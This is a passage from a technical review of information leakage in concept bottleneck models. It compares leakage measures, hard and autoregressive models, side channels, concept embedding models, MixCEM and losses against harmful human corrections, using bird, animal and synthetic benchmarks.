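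The third row adapts an example from *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022). Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, so a model with only these two concepts should not be able to tell them apart. Suppose the encoder gives the two concepts equal values for cats (0.9 and 0.9, or 0.7 and 0.7, equally often) and unequal values for dogs (0.9 and 0.7, or the reverse, also equally often). The model can then identify the animal from the two values together, though not from either one alone.

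| Case | Surplus accuracy | Average CTL | I(Y; Ĉ \| C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared concept | 50 points | 1 | 1 bit |
| A second concept separates the classes | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The class is coded in a pair of values | 50 points | 0 | 1 bit |

The second row matters most in practice. When the true concepts determine the label, as they do on CUB after majority voting, surplus accuracy and the measure from Makonnen and colleagues are both zero however badly the model leaks. Parisini and colleagues trained two such models on the coloured shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both got every concept and every label right. Replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones changed only the decimals, but while label accuracy stayed at 100% for the λ = 0.1 model, it fell to about 33% for the λ = 0.01 model. CTL and ICL were higher for the λ = 0.01 model.

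The third row is contrived, and a code that can't be detected from either value alone may be rare. Still, a CTL near zero doesn't prove that a model has no leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues measured 0.052 for a standard CBM, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.002 for an energy-based CBM, which scores how well images, concepts and labels fit together. The energy-based model has the lowest value, but it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its predictions don't require extra information in the concept values.

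Parisini and colleagues also tested how well their scores predict the effect of edits. They trained 60 or 70 models on each of six synthetic datasets and recorded how much accuracy each model lost to leakage once all its concepts were correct. The correlation between CTL and this loss ranged from 0.54 to 0.84, so CTL accounts for roughly 30% to 70% of the variation. ICL predicted the loss slightly less well on most datasets. This is good evidence that leakage and failed corrections are correlated, but it comes from artificial data and doesn't cover the partial corrections that Verghese and colleagues study.

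An older measure, the oracle impurity score, did worse. It uses small networks to predict each true concept from every other concept's value, and it was well above zero even for hard models, which Parisini and colleagues treat as free of leakage. They also argue that a model must be leaking if correcting its concepts lowers its accuracy, but this doesn't always hold, because a poor replacement value or a label that marks a hidden wing as not black can also lower accuracy.

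Makonnen and colleagues validated their measure mostly on synthetic values in which they could set the amount of leakage. Their estimates usually fell as they reduced the leakage, but some were negative, although the true amount of information can't be. The results depended on the classifier, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a blunter test. It shuffles the concept labels across the training images, so that they no longer describe the images, and retrains the model. If accuracy stays above chance, the concept layer is carrying class information that doesn't come from the concepts. The test shows whether a design can leak, but not how much it leaks when trained with correct concept labels.

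### What it costs to stop the leaks

Hard concepts are either zero or one, so they have no decimals that could carry extra information. Havasi and colleagues train the label predictor on true concept values, so it can't learn a code based on decimals. For a new input, they draw zeros and ones from the encoder's probabilities, run the label predictor on each draw and average the answers.

They traced the lower accuracy of such models partly to encoders that predict each concept separately. Such an encoder may give both "fur" and "scales" a fair probability, and some draws will then contain both. A soft model can learn to handle this combination, but a hard one can't. Their *autoregressive* model predicts the concepts one at a time and takes the earlier draws into account, so drawing "fur" can rule out "scales". The results on CUB were:

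| Model | All 112 concepts right at once | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The first column is a harsh test, since one wrong entry in 112 fails it. Even so, a model that correctly identifies 82% of the birds but almost never produces a correct list is not getting its answers from the list. Corrections quickly made the jointly trained soft models worse and the hard models better. The bird comparison is slightly uneven, because the soft models had linear label predictors and the hard ones had two-layer networks. But the same pattern appeared in hospital records, where all the models used two layers to predict a patient's early-warning score from 22 concepts such as "severe fever".

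The autoregressive model took about 4.6 hours to train on the CUB bird images, compared with 53 minutes for a soft model. Its accuracy has also varied in later work. With shorter training, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports 76.1% on CUB for the autoregressive model and 64.4% for the plain hard model. Coordinating the concepts better also cannot make up for missing ones. On the clothing images with eight concepts, *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* reports 52.3% for the autoregressive model and 91.2% for the leaking CBM.

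*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* keeps continuous values but penalises any information they carry beyond the concept. Ordinary training requires only that the concept can be recovered from its value, so a value that encoded the entire photograph would meet this requirement. The paper's "minimal" CBM adds random noise to each value and a loss that pulls the value toward +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the opening example, A and B would both move toward +3, and the noise would hide much of the remaining difference between them. This also simplifies editing, because a user's "yes" is always +3 and no percentile rule is needed.

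To test this, the researchers left some relevant properties out of the concept set and measured how much more the concept values reduced uncertainty about those properties than the true concepts did. Each cell below gives this extra reduction, followed by task accuracy.

| Dataset | Standard CBM | Weak penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (robot arm with objects) | 28.1% / 99.9% | 10.7% / 92.7% | 6.7% / 46.0% | 0.0% / 24.9% |
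| Shapes3D (coloured shapes) | 18.1% / 100% | 2.5% / 100% | 0.2% / 32.2% | 0.0% / 30.1% |
| CUB, with 12 of 27 concept groups | 3.8% / 77.6% | 3.4% / 78.3% | 2.8% / 77.4% | 2.4% / 73.5% |

The fall to 24.9% on MPI3D is less bad than it looks, because the autoregressive hard model scored 24.2%, so the named concepts probably support little more than that. The other 75 points came from information that the display did not show. The paper treats losing them as a gain in honesty, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model with an incomplete concept set should keep some of this information. On Shapes3D, the weak penalty removed most of the hidden information, yet accuracy stayed at 100%. The small remainder was enough to solve the task, so a large drop in measured leakage can be misleading.

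The standard CBM's values leaked even information that had no bearing on the answer. In Shapes3D, they removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the objects' orientation. Every version of the penalty reduced this figure to zero. On CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs, even the strong version only reduced the hidden information from 18.5% to 17.6%. The paper acknowledges that complete removal is hard on such varied images.

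Edits worked best with weak and medium penalties, especially when the researchers corrected only some of the concepts. On an animal dataset where every model already leaked little, the penalty made almost no difference to how well edits worked.

A designer can also restrict which concepts each class may use. In the clothing model from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, "T-shirt" depends only on "tops" and cannot use the decimals of the "shoes" value. A version of the model without these restrictions had a surplus of 30 points, while the restricted version had a surplus of zero and an accuracy of about 57%. The designer has to know in advance which concepts matter for which class. A surplus of zero also does not rule out the kind of leak in the second row of the table of measures.

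*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports a remedy for leakage that doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. It penalises I(X; C), the total information that the concept values carry about the input, while rewarding information about the label. On CUB, the accuracy of a joint soft model rose from 70.8% to 72.7%, and its oracle impurity score fell from 4.7 to 2.0. But a penalty on total information doesn't distinguish information that belongs to a concept from information that doesn't, and the reward for predicting the label can favour the information that leaks. The minimal CBM avoids this by penalising only the information that remains once the true concept is known.

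The paper's own measurements also complicate its explanation, because the standard CBMs carried less information about the input than the penalised ones, and the penalty should have had the opposite effect. The paper suggests that standard models discard useful information along with the rest. Trials of six penalty strengths were inconclusive. The evidence on leakage comes from the oracle impurity score and a related score, and Parisini and colleagues found both well above zero for hard models.

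The figures for corrections are harder to interpret. On CUB, accuracy averaged over a series of corrections was 54% without the penalty and about 65% with it. Both averages are lower than the accuracy the paper reports for the same types of model before any correction, even though it reports that the penalised models improve steadily with each group of concepts corrected.

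## Extra channels for what the concepts leave out

Removing leaked information barely reduces a model's accuracy when the named concepts are enough to determine the answer, but when they aren't, the model may need the leaked information to be accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of a model that has to recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales.

Suppose such a model has to name four equally common animals, and its only concept is "has legs":

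| | Scales | No scales |
|---|---|---|
| Legs | Lizard | Newt |
| No legs | Snake | Earthworm |

The true value of "has legs" narrows the choice to two animals, so a model that uses nothing else can be right only half the time. But the photograph also shows the animal's skin, which settles the matter. The information about the label Y that the input X adds to the true concepts C is:

```
I(Y; X | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | X, C) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit
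```

A strict bottleneck without leakage cannot use this bit. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) trained several designs on all the concepts in a dataset and again on a random fraction of them. They used the CUB birds and AwA2, a set of animal photographs with 50 classes and 85 concepts. The table gives label accuracy without any corrections.

| Model | Birds, all 112 concepts | Birds, a quarter of them | Animals, all 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
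|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| Standard CBM | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| Hybrid CBM | 73.7% | 72.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |

The standard CBM lost 14.5 points on the birds and about 11 on the animals. It was a jointly trained soft model, which can leak information beyond the named concepts, so a model with less leakage would probably have lost more. The last two designs have extra channels for information the concepts leave out, and they lost at most 2.3 points.

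Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete concept sets are normal, because labelling is expensive and nobody can list in advance every property that a future task will need. Designers must then either let other information through or accept that concept models don't suit most real problems. Parisini and colleagues are willing to accept the second option. If the true concepts can't predict the label well enough and no more concepts are available, they advise concluding that the task doesn't suit a concept-based approach with that dataset. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a position in between. It accepts that extra information about the label can be useful if designers control it well, but treats information leaking from one concept into another as always undesirable.

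### Unnamed activations beside the concepts

A *hybrid CBM*, which later papers trace to Mahinpei and colleagues, adds unnamed activations z to the named concept values ĉ. The label predictor takes both as input, so the output is f(ĉ, z) instead of f(ĉ). z has no concept labels, and only the task loss shapes what it holds. It is a *side channel*, meaning that information can reach the output through it without passing through the named concepts. An intervention replaces a value in ĉ and leaves z unchanged.

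In the animal example, z would ideally hold one number for scales. Suppose the encoder misses a lizard's legs in long grass and the model answers "snake". A user sets "has legs" to 1, z still indicates scales, and the answer changes to "lizard". But z also has room for the model's whole guess, "snake". If it holds that, the label predictor can read the answer from z and ignore the legs, and the same edit does nothing. On photographs where the encoder is right, both versions classify every animal correctly, so the ordinary training losses do little to favor the version where z holds only scales.

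Large hybrids behave much like the second version. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) found that hybrids were accurate on birds and celebrity faces, but that correcting their concepts had little effect. In Espinosa Zarlenga's later experiments with an incomplete set of bird concepts, hybrids with a small side channel responded to corrections, while those with 500 unnamed activations hardly did.

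Mahinpei and colleagues recommended training that explicitly minimises the information shared between dimensions, both named and unnamed. This would make z less likely to repeat "has legs". Debot and Marra (2025) object in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* that such training does not limit how much the model relies on whatever else z contains.

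They also point out that a side channel may contribute to the prediction even when the concept set is complete. Under the earlier rule, the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The unnamed activations can represent "first but not second" and "second but not first", so a linear label predictor only has to add them. Each weight is still readable, but the combinations that decide the answer are not labeled for the user.

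### Two vectors for each concept

A *concept embedding model* (CEM) has no separate block of unnamed activations. It gives each concept two vectors, one for when the concept is present (c⁺) and one for when it is absent (c⁻), and computes both from the photograph. A small scoring function reads the two vectors and estimates the probability p̂ that the concept is present. The model then mixes them:

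```
ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ · cᵢ⁺(x) + (1 − p̂ᵢ) · cᵢ⁻(x)
```

The mixed vector is the *concept embedding*. The label predictor receives all the concept embeddings, while the user sees only the probabilities. To intervene, the user sets p̂ᵢ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors.

Take the lizard in long grass again. Suppose the first number in each vector concerns legs and the second concerns scales, with c⁺ = (1, 1) and c⁻ = (−1, 1). The encoder gives "has legs" a probability of only 0.2:

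```
before the edit:  0.2 × (1, 1) + 0.8 × (−1, 1) = (−0.6, 1)   snake
after the edit:   1.0 × (1, 1) + 0.0 × (−1, 1) = ( 1.0, 1)   lizard
```

The edit corrects the legs and keeps the scales because a CEM stores its extra information where an edit does not overwrite it. In the red-wing example, by contrast, writing 1 into an ordinary concept value erased the decimals that distinguished the two species.

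Real vectors are not so tidy. Researchers often use 16 numbers per vector and do not assign a meaning to any of them, so a model with 112 concepts passes 1,792 numbers to its label predictor. With a linear label predictor, setting p̂ᵢ to 1 changes a class's score by

```
(1 − p̂ᵢ) · wᵢ · (cᵢ⁺(x) − cᵢ⁻(x))
```

where wᵢ holds the fixed weights for that concept and class. Both vectors come from the photograph, which is why the effect of an edit depends on the image, as Lai and colleagues noted.

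The change can also be close to zero, because the concept and task losses don't require the two vectors to differ. If the encoder produces the same vector v(x) for both, the scoring function can still predict "has legs" from it, so the display is correct, and the label predictor can still predict the animal. But mixing v(x) with itself gives v(x) at any probability, so editing the probability has no effect. Real CEMs trained on these two losses alone seem to drift toward identical vectors. In Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, they improved only slightly when he corrected their concepts on the full bird task, and not at all on the incomplete one.

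### Correcting concepts at random during training

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues introduced CEMs together with a remedy, *RandInt*, which intervenes on random concepts during training. At each step, every concept has a 25% chance of having its predicted probability replaced by the true label. With 112 concepts, about 28 are replaced per step on average. The label predictor is therefore trained on mixtures of true and predicted concepts, which the three training methods of Koh and colleagues do not provide.

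RandInt also makes the two vectors more distinct. When training sets p̂ to 1, the label predictor receives only c⁺, so an error in the final answer changes c⁺ but not c⁻. CEMs trained this way responded much more strongly to corrections. On celebrity faces, with only six concepts for 256 classes, they overtook even the CBMs with ordinary concept values once most concepts were correct. The gain levelled off at a replacement rate of around 25%. RandInt did not help the other designs in the comparison, including hybrids, to a similar degree.

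*Learning to Receive Help* (2023) criticises two simplifications in RandInt. The loss penalises a wrong answer equally whether the model has received one correction or a hundred, and every concept is equally likely to be corrected. The paper's own model, IntCEM, learns which concepts a person should correct, and its loss penalises mistakes more heavily after more corrections.

Parisini and colleagues have a more basic worry, which they call *alignment leakage*. On a photograph of an animal with legs, training mostly adjusts c⁺ to help name the animal and adjusts c⁻ much less. The vector that matches the truth may then predict the animal better than the other vector. When a user corrects "has legs", the model switches to the better predictor, and accuracy rises for reasons that may have little to do with legs. They measured how much more the matching vectors revealed about the label and found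 a clear excess on CUB and on a synthetic tabular dataset, mostly with strong concept training and frequent random interventions. They found none on two sets of synthetic images or on photographs of skin lesions, so alignment leakage can't fully explain why RandInt works. But because it can raise accuracy, a rising accuracy curve is weak evidence that a CEM uses a concept as its name suggests.

CEMs lost little accuracy when users set a few concepts to the wrong value. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues suggest that this is because the "wrong" vector still carries information about the task. This protects users who make a mistake, but it also means that a deliberate edit affects the output less than the display implies.

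### The argument for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 paper argues that designers should stop trying to eliminate leakage and instead encourage a *benign* kind. He divides each concept's representation into the part that an intervention changes, C̄ᵢ, and a residual part, Rᵢ, that it leaves alone. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

```
sufficiency:    I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)
localisation:   I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)
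```

The subscript −i means "all concepts except i". Sufficiency requires the residual part to hold all the information about the label that is in the photograph but not in the named concepts. Localisation requires the editable part of a concept to add as much information about the label as the true concept would. If the residual part already contains that information, the editable part adds nothing new and localisation fails.

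In a hybrid CBM, the unnamed activations z are the residual part. For the four animals and an accurate encoder, each condition requires 1 bit:

| What z holds | Sufficiency | Localisation | Result of correcting "has legs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 1 bit | Two animals remain possible |
| Scales | 1 bit | 1 bit | The right animal, if the label predictor uses both parts |
| The animal's name | 1 bit | 0 bits | Possibly no change |

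The qualification in the second row matters because a label predictor may ignore well-organised concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges this, so he presents benign leakage as necessary for a model that is both accurate and responsive, but not as a guarantee. Verghese and colleagues have since proved that corrections can do serious harm even when the two conditions very nearly hold.

To encourage benign leakage, he adds a third term to the loss:

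```
L_int = average of L_Y( f(g(x | C := c)), y )

total loss = L_Y + λ · L_C + λ_int · L_int
```

Here g(x | C := c) is the encoder's output after the true labels replace every named concept. In a hybrid, the side channel z stays in place, so L_int measures how well the model predicts the label when a person has corrected all the named concepts. In a strict CBM, which has no side channel, L_int is the loss used in independent training. Computing L_int takes one more run of the label predictor for each training example, and it added about 10% to the training time of a CEM.

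The proof that L_int favours sufficiency is short. After full correction, the label predictor sees the true concepts C and the residual part R. If it is flexible enough to make the best use of them, the lowest loss it can reach is

```
H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)
```

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by raising the second term, which is the information needed for sufficiency. This second term can't exceed I(Y; X | C) because R comes from the photograph.

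The proof doesn't establish localisation, because L_int is also zero if z holds the animal's name. Espinosa Zarlenga's hypothesis is that localisation comes from *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn simpler solutions when several fit the data. When every corrected example includes the true value of "has legs", the encoder only has to supply information about scales, and encoding legs again in z would make the solution more complex. One piece of support is that an ordinary network with no concept loss also began to respond to edits when he trained it with L_int.

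A second incentive does not depend on simplicity. If the encoder sometimes misjudges legs, a label predictor that relies on z repeats those mistakes, while one that uses the corrected value avoids them and gets a lower L_int. This incentive disappears if the network has memorised its training photographs, because z then contains no mistakes to avoid. One of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments points to this weakness. On SUN, a dataset of scenes with 717 classes and only about 20 images in each, he randomly switched off 75% of the unnamed activations during training to prevent memorisation and make the label predictor rely more on the concepts.

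### The test with 22 bird concepts

The main experiment uses 22 of the 112 CUB concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga compared a hybrid trained with L_int to an independently trained CBM, which he gives as an example of a model with very little leakage. The hybrid had 500 unnamed activations, more than 20 for every named one.

| | Hybrid with L_int | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Species right, no corrections | 73.3% | 47.6% |
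| Concept accuracy (average AUC) | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The hybrid also improved as he corrected its concepts. After several corrections it was more accurate than the independent model was with all 22 concepts correct, so the side channel was very probably still supplying information. The same loss made large hybrids and CEMs without RandInt responsive to corrections on other datasets, including the animal dataset with nine concepts.

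This is strong evidence against the claim that leakage always prevents useful corrections, but weaker evidence about the size of the benefit, because independently trained models are at a disadvantage when nobody corrects their concepts. Comparing against the jointly trained CBM in the first table, which scored 56.5% with a quarter of the bird concepts, would cut the gap from 26 points to 17.

It also matters where the leaked information is stored. On the animals with nine concepts, jointly trained CBMs with ordinary concept values became more accurate than the independent model when Espinosa Zarlenga added L_int. But their accuracy fell as he corrected their concepts, because the corrections replaced the values that held the extra information.

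He then asked whether the hybrid used its concepts the same way as the independent model. Both had linear label predictors, so for each species he listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. The hybrid and the independent model shared 4.31 of the five on average. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without L_int shared 2.01 with the independent model. Since the hybrid had 522 inputs, two random lists would almost never overlap. Shorter and longer lists gave much the same pattern.

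L_int clearly changes which inputs receive the largest weights, but it is less clear whether it makes the hybrid reach its answers the way the independent model does. The comparison shows which inputs rank highest, not how much the others contribute together, and hundreds of unnamed activations with small weights can outweigh a few concepts with large ones. The weights are also hard to compare, since a named concept lies between 0 and 1 while an unnamed activation has no fixed range. An activation that varies by 20 needs a weight of only 0.1 to move a score as far as a concept with a weight of 2. The accuracy figures also show that something outside the 22 concepts determines many of the answers.

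### What the user can no longer work out

Parisini and colleagues object to this kind of model even when corrections raise its accuracy. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread through the body, which none of the biopsy concepts record. If the model picks up hints of this spread and stores them where doctors can't see them, a doctor who reads the concepts can't tell why it recommended a treatment, and so can't properly supervise it.

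Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions when its concepts are incomplete, leaky or not. This seems to confuse explaining why an animal belongs to a class with explaining why the model chose that class. If a strict model's only concept is "has legs", a user can't learn from it why an animal is a lizard and not a newt. But a user who knows its label predictor can explain exactly why the model answered "lizard", because the answer follows from the displayed value. With a side channel, the user loses that explanation too. He argues more persuasively that a partial explanation is still useful, and he sees no reason to prefer a model that explains no more and is much less accurate. Whether there is a reason depends on what the user needs. Someone sorting bird photographs may reasonably choose the hybrid, while a doctor who has to justify a treatment may not.

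The side channel can also affect a prediction without showing up in the usual scores. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a person is male by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", and notes that such leaks are hard to detect because they do not directly hurt performance. Parisini and colleagues add that a model can do well under intervention and still have leakage, and that leakier CEMs may even respond better to intervention. Espinosa Zarlenga uses a similar observation to defend leakage. The two sides largely agree on what happens to accuracy, but disagree about whether accuracy after corrections is an adequate test of interpretability.

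Debot and Marra offer a more direct test. They run a model twice, once normally and once with its side channel's output replaced by values that don't depend on the photograph. Their *Sidechannel Independence Score* (SIS) is the share of predictions that stay the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even on a task where they didn't need the side channel because the concepts were sufficient and the label predictors were flexible enough to work from those concepts alone.

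They also trained models with a penalty on the difference between the two runs. On a face dataset, a linear model predicting whether a person was young scored 84.8% with the penalty and 84.9% without it. The penalty moved many of the largest weights from unnamed activations to concepts such as "grey hair", and the penalised models also responded more to corrections. The penalty worked badly where linear models needed the side channel. For example, linear models trained to add two handwritten digits could not be both accurate and independent of the side channel.

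Espinosa Zarlenga did not report this score for his hybrid, and a high score may be the wrong goal for it. Suppose z in the animal model holds only scales, as he recommends. With z disconnected, the model has to guess between two animals, so about half the predictions change and the SIS is about 50%. A model with an incomplete concept set can't have both sufficiency and a near-perfect SIS. For the bird hybrid, if disconnecting the 500 activations reduced accuracy to the independent model's 47.6%, at least a quarter of its answers would have to change. Users could still learn from the score how often the displayed concepts were not enough to produce the answer, which concept accuracy and correction curves don't measure.

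CEMs are harder to defend against the objections. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* rejects leakage between concepts outright, and Parisini and colleagues found a lot of it in CEM vectors. They also cite an experiment in which CEMs kept essentially the same accuracy on CUB after losing up to 90% of their concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga would call this a strength when concept sets are incomplete. But it also suggests that the named concepts contribute little to the finished model's accuracy when nobody corrects it.

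### Leakage poisoning

Espinosa Zarlenga sets aside one safety objection that he accepts as legitimate, which is that leaked information may become unreliable when inputs differ from the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues studied this by adding "salt and pepper" noise to test photographs. This noise consists of random specks like those a faulty camera might produce. They chose noise that left the photographs recognizable to a person, so an expert could still correct the concepts.

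A strict CBM recovers fully from noise once an expert has corrected every concept, because its label predictor then receives the same list of zeros and ones for a noisy photograph as for a clean one. On CIFAR-10, a strict CBM with all its concepts corrected was 89.3% accurate on both. A CEM does not recover, because correcting a concept's probability only selects a vector, and that vector is computed from the noisy photograph.

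Suppose noise changes the lizard's "has legs" vector from c⁺ = (1, 1) to (1, −0.5). The user correctly sets the probability to 1, but the model receives (1, −0.5), which indicates legs and no scales, and predicts "newt". The researchers call this *leakage poisoning*. Noise corrupts the part of the representation that the user can't edit, which spoils the benefit of the edits. When they projected the vectors of clean and noisy bird photographs onto a plane, the two groups remained separate even after every concept had been corrected.

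They therefore propose a minimum standard, *bounded intervenability*. After a user corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that sees only those true values. In the animal example, once a user confirms that the animal has legs, the model should choose correctly between lizard and newt at least half the time. A poisoned model can do worse than this, which makes it less accurate than guessing without the photograph.

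### A gate on the leaked part

Their remedy, *MixCEM*, splits each vector into a fixed part and a part that depends on the photograph:

```
cᵢ⁺ = c̄ᵢ⁺ + (1 − H(p̂ᵢ)) · rᵢ⁺(x)
cᵢ⁻ = c̄ᵢ⁻ + (1 − H(p̂ᵢ)) · rᵢ⁻(x)
```

The fixed vectors c̄ are the same for every photograph, so noise can't corrupt them. The residual vectors r carry the leaked information. H(p̂) measures the encoder's uncertainty about the concept in bits, from 0 when it is certain to 1 when it gives a probability of 0.5. The factor in front of r shrinks as this uncertainty grows, from 0.92 for a probability of 0.99 to 0.53 for 0.9 and 0.03 for 0.6. The researchers chose uncertainty to control this factor because their encoders were much less certain about noisy photographs than about clean ones.

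In the noisy lizard example, suppose the fixed vector is (1, 0) and the corrupted residual is (0, −0.5). If the encoder gives "has legs" a probability of 0.6, the gate shrinks the residual to about (0, −0.015). The user's edit then selects a vector very close to (1, 0). The model loses the information about scales, but the photograph no longer pushes it strongly toward "newt".

Training reinforces this with an additional loss that requires the model to predict the label from the true concepts and the fixed vectors alone, with all leakage switched off. L_int is similar but leaves the side channel on. Training also uses RandInt and drops residual vectors at random so that the label predictor learns to work without them.

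On clean photographs, MixCEM was about as accurate as a CEM, scoring 74.5% against 74.4% on the incomplete bird task and 88.7% against 90.1% on the incomplete animal task. The main difference appeared when the researchers corrected concepts on noisy photographs. On the animals with nine concepts, MixCEM's accuracy was up to about 48 percentage points higher than the CEM's and 41 higher than IntCEM's. On the celebrity faces with all six concepts corrected, it scored 69.2% on clean photographs and 62.5% on noisy ones. It also did better under other changes, such as blurring and lower resolution.

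The gate helps much less when nobody makes corrections. With noise in 5% of the pixels, MixCEM identified 29.7% of birds on the incomplete task and the CEM 24.1%. Both were right on about 74% of clean photographs, so MixCEM's main benefit is to keep a person's corrections useful. MixCEM also fell below the minimum standard on CIFAR-10 and briefly on the faces, which the researchers attribute to errors in the concept labels.

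MixCEM needs a person who can still recognise the concepts in a damaged image, and on incomplete tasks it does not always regain its clean accuracy even when that person corrects every concept. The gate also depends on the encoder becoming less confident when an image is unfamiliar. If the encoder gives "has legs" a probability of 0.99 on an unfamiliar photograph, the gate stays 92% open and the corrupted residual reaches the label predictor almost in full.

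## Corrections that are few, mistaken or linked

To correct everything the model predicts about one CUB photograph, a person would have to check 112 concepts. Few people will do that for one image, let alone for a day's X-rays. They are more likely to fix only two or three entries that look wrong. Yet the loss L_int trains a model only for the case in which every named concept is correct, and researchers often report accuracy for that same case.

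Verghese and colleagues measure what happens on the way there. Let S be the set of concepts that a person has corrected:

```
R(S)    = average of L( f(ĉ with the concepts in S corrected, z), y )
harm(S) = R(S) − R(∅)
```

R(S) is the *risk*, or average loss, after those corrections, and R(∅) is the risk without any. If the model has a side channel z, the corrections leave it unchanged. When R(S) − R(∅) is positive, accurate corrections have made the predictions worse on average, which is called *intervention harm*. It is *endpoint* harm if S contains every named concept and *partial* harm if S contains only some.

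A model can have partial harm without endpoint harm. In the earlier example, two mistakes nearly cancelled, so correcting only one made the answer wrong, and correcting both made it right again. That example covered a single input, whereas R(S) is an average over all inputs.

### How an accurate correction can move an error

Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for benign leakage (sufficiency and localisation) concern what information each part of a model holds. In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues proved that a model can come as close as we like to meeting these conditions and still do much worse after an accurate correction. Their proof constructs such a model and can be followed using small numbers.

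Suppose a clinic gives each patient a severity score. Swelling adds 1 point and infection adds 3. Half the patients have swelling and half have an infection, independently of each other. The model has a concept for swelling but none for infection, so it relies on the side channel for the infection. But z doesn't hold "infection" directly. It records whether infection matches the *predicted* value for swelling, and the label predictor reverses this code:

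```
s = swelling, u = infection, ŝ = predicted swelling (each 0 or 1)

true score:         s + 3u
side channel:       z = 0 if ŝ = u, otherwise 1
decoded infection:  0 if ŝ = z, otherwise 1
predicted score:    ŝ + 3 × decoded infection
```

If nobody edits anything, the decoding always works. The score is wrong only when the encoder gets swelling wrong, and then only by 1 point. Now take a patient with swelling and no infection, whose true score is 1, and suppose the encoder misses the swelling:

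| | Swelling | z | Decoded infection | Predicted score | Off by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After the correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The user is right about the swelling, but z still describes infection relative to the old swelling value, so the label predictor decodes an infection that the patient doesn't have. The error moves from swelling to infection and triples. If the encoder is wrong about 1% of patients, correcting swelling raises the mean squared error from 0.01 to 0.09. In general, the correction multiplies the mean squared error by b², where b is the weight of the missing factor.

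This model meets the localisation condition exactly and nearly meets the sufficiency condition, since z provides 0.92 of the required 1 bit of information about infection.

The theorem allows unlimited harm only because b has no limit. For a fixed b, the harm approaches zero as the encoder improves. L_int would also penalise this model, because it computes the loss after exactly this correction. A side channel that stored infection directly would bring that loss to zero. The proof therefore leaves open whether trained models behave this way. It shows that knowing what a side channel contains is not enough to tell whether an edit is safe, because the result also depends on how the label predictor uses it.

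### Training against harmful steps

Verghese and colleagues propose a further loss, which penalises any single correction that makes a prediction worse:

```
L_mono = average of max( 0, loss with S and i corrected − loss with S corrected )

total loss = L_Y + λ · L_C + λ_int · L_int + λ_mono · L_mono
```

Here i is another concept, not in S. If the loss on a photograph is 0.40 after two corrections and 0.55 after a third, the penalty is 0.15. If the third correction lowers the loss, the penalty is zero. With fifty concepts, there are about 10¹⁵ possible sets S, so the training procedure samples five random steps for each batch of examples, with early and late corrections equally likely. The penalty can change the side channel and the label predictor but not the predicted concept values. Without that restriction, those values became less accurate in tests on synthetic data.

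Those synthetic tests used hybrid models with five named concepts, in tasks that also depended on 2 to 15 concepts the models lacked. Five concepts are few enough to try all 32 sets and all 120 orders of correction. Without L_int or L_mono, 84% of the orders were harmful. L_int alone removed the average endpoint harm but left partial harm. Adding L_mono cut the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%, but L_mono alone was less effective at reducing endpoint harm. With moderate settings, accuracy before correction changed by at most 0.043 percentage points. Endpoint harm and harmful orders became more common as the answer depended more on the missing concepts, but the worst partial harm stayed the same size.

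In the bird test, the researchers drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts from CUB's 312 attributes and trained three hybrids on each set. They corrected the concepts in the same 512 random orders for every model. Without either loss, the mean endpoint harm was 0.0198. L_int reduced it to −0.0019, so full correction helped slightly. The table shows the effect of adding L_mono.

| | L_int only | L_int and L_mono |
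|---|---|---|
| Largest partial harm found (mean) | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Orders that include a harmful state | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Species right, no corrections | 78.21% | 78.11% |
| Concept error (mean squared) | 0.156 | 0.146 |

The hybrids without either loss identified 77.94% of the birds, so the extra losses did not make identification less accurate. But they made the displayed concepts somewhat less accurate. Without the losses, the concept error was 0.141.

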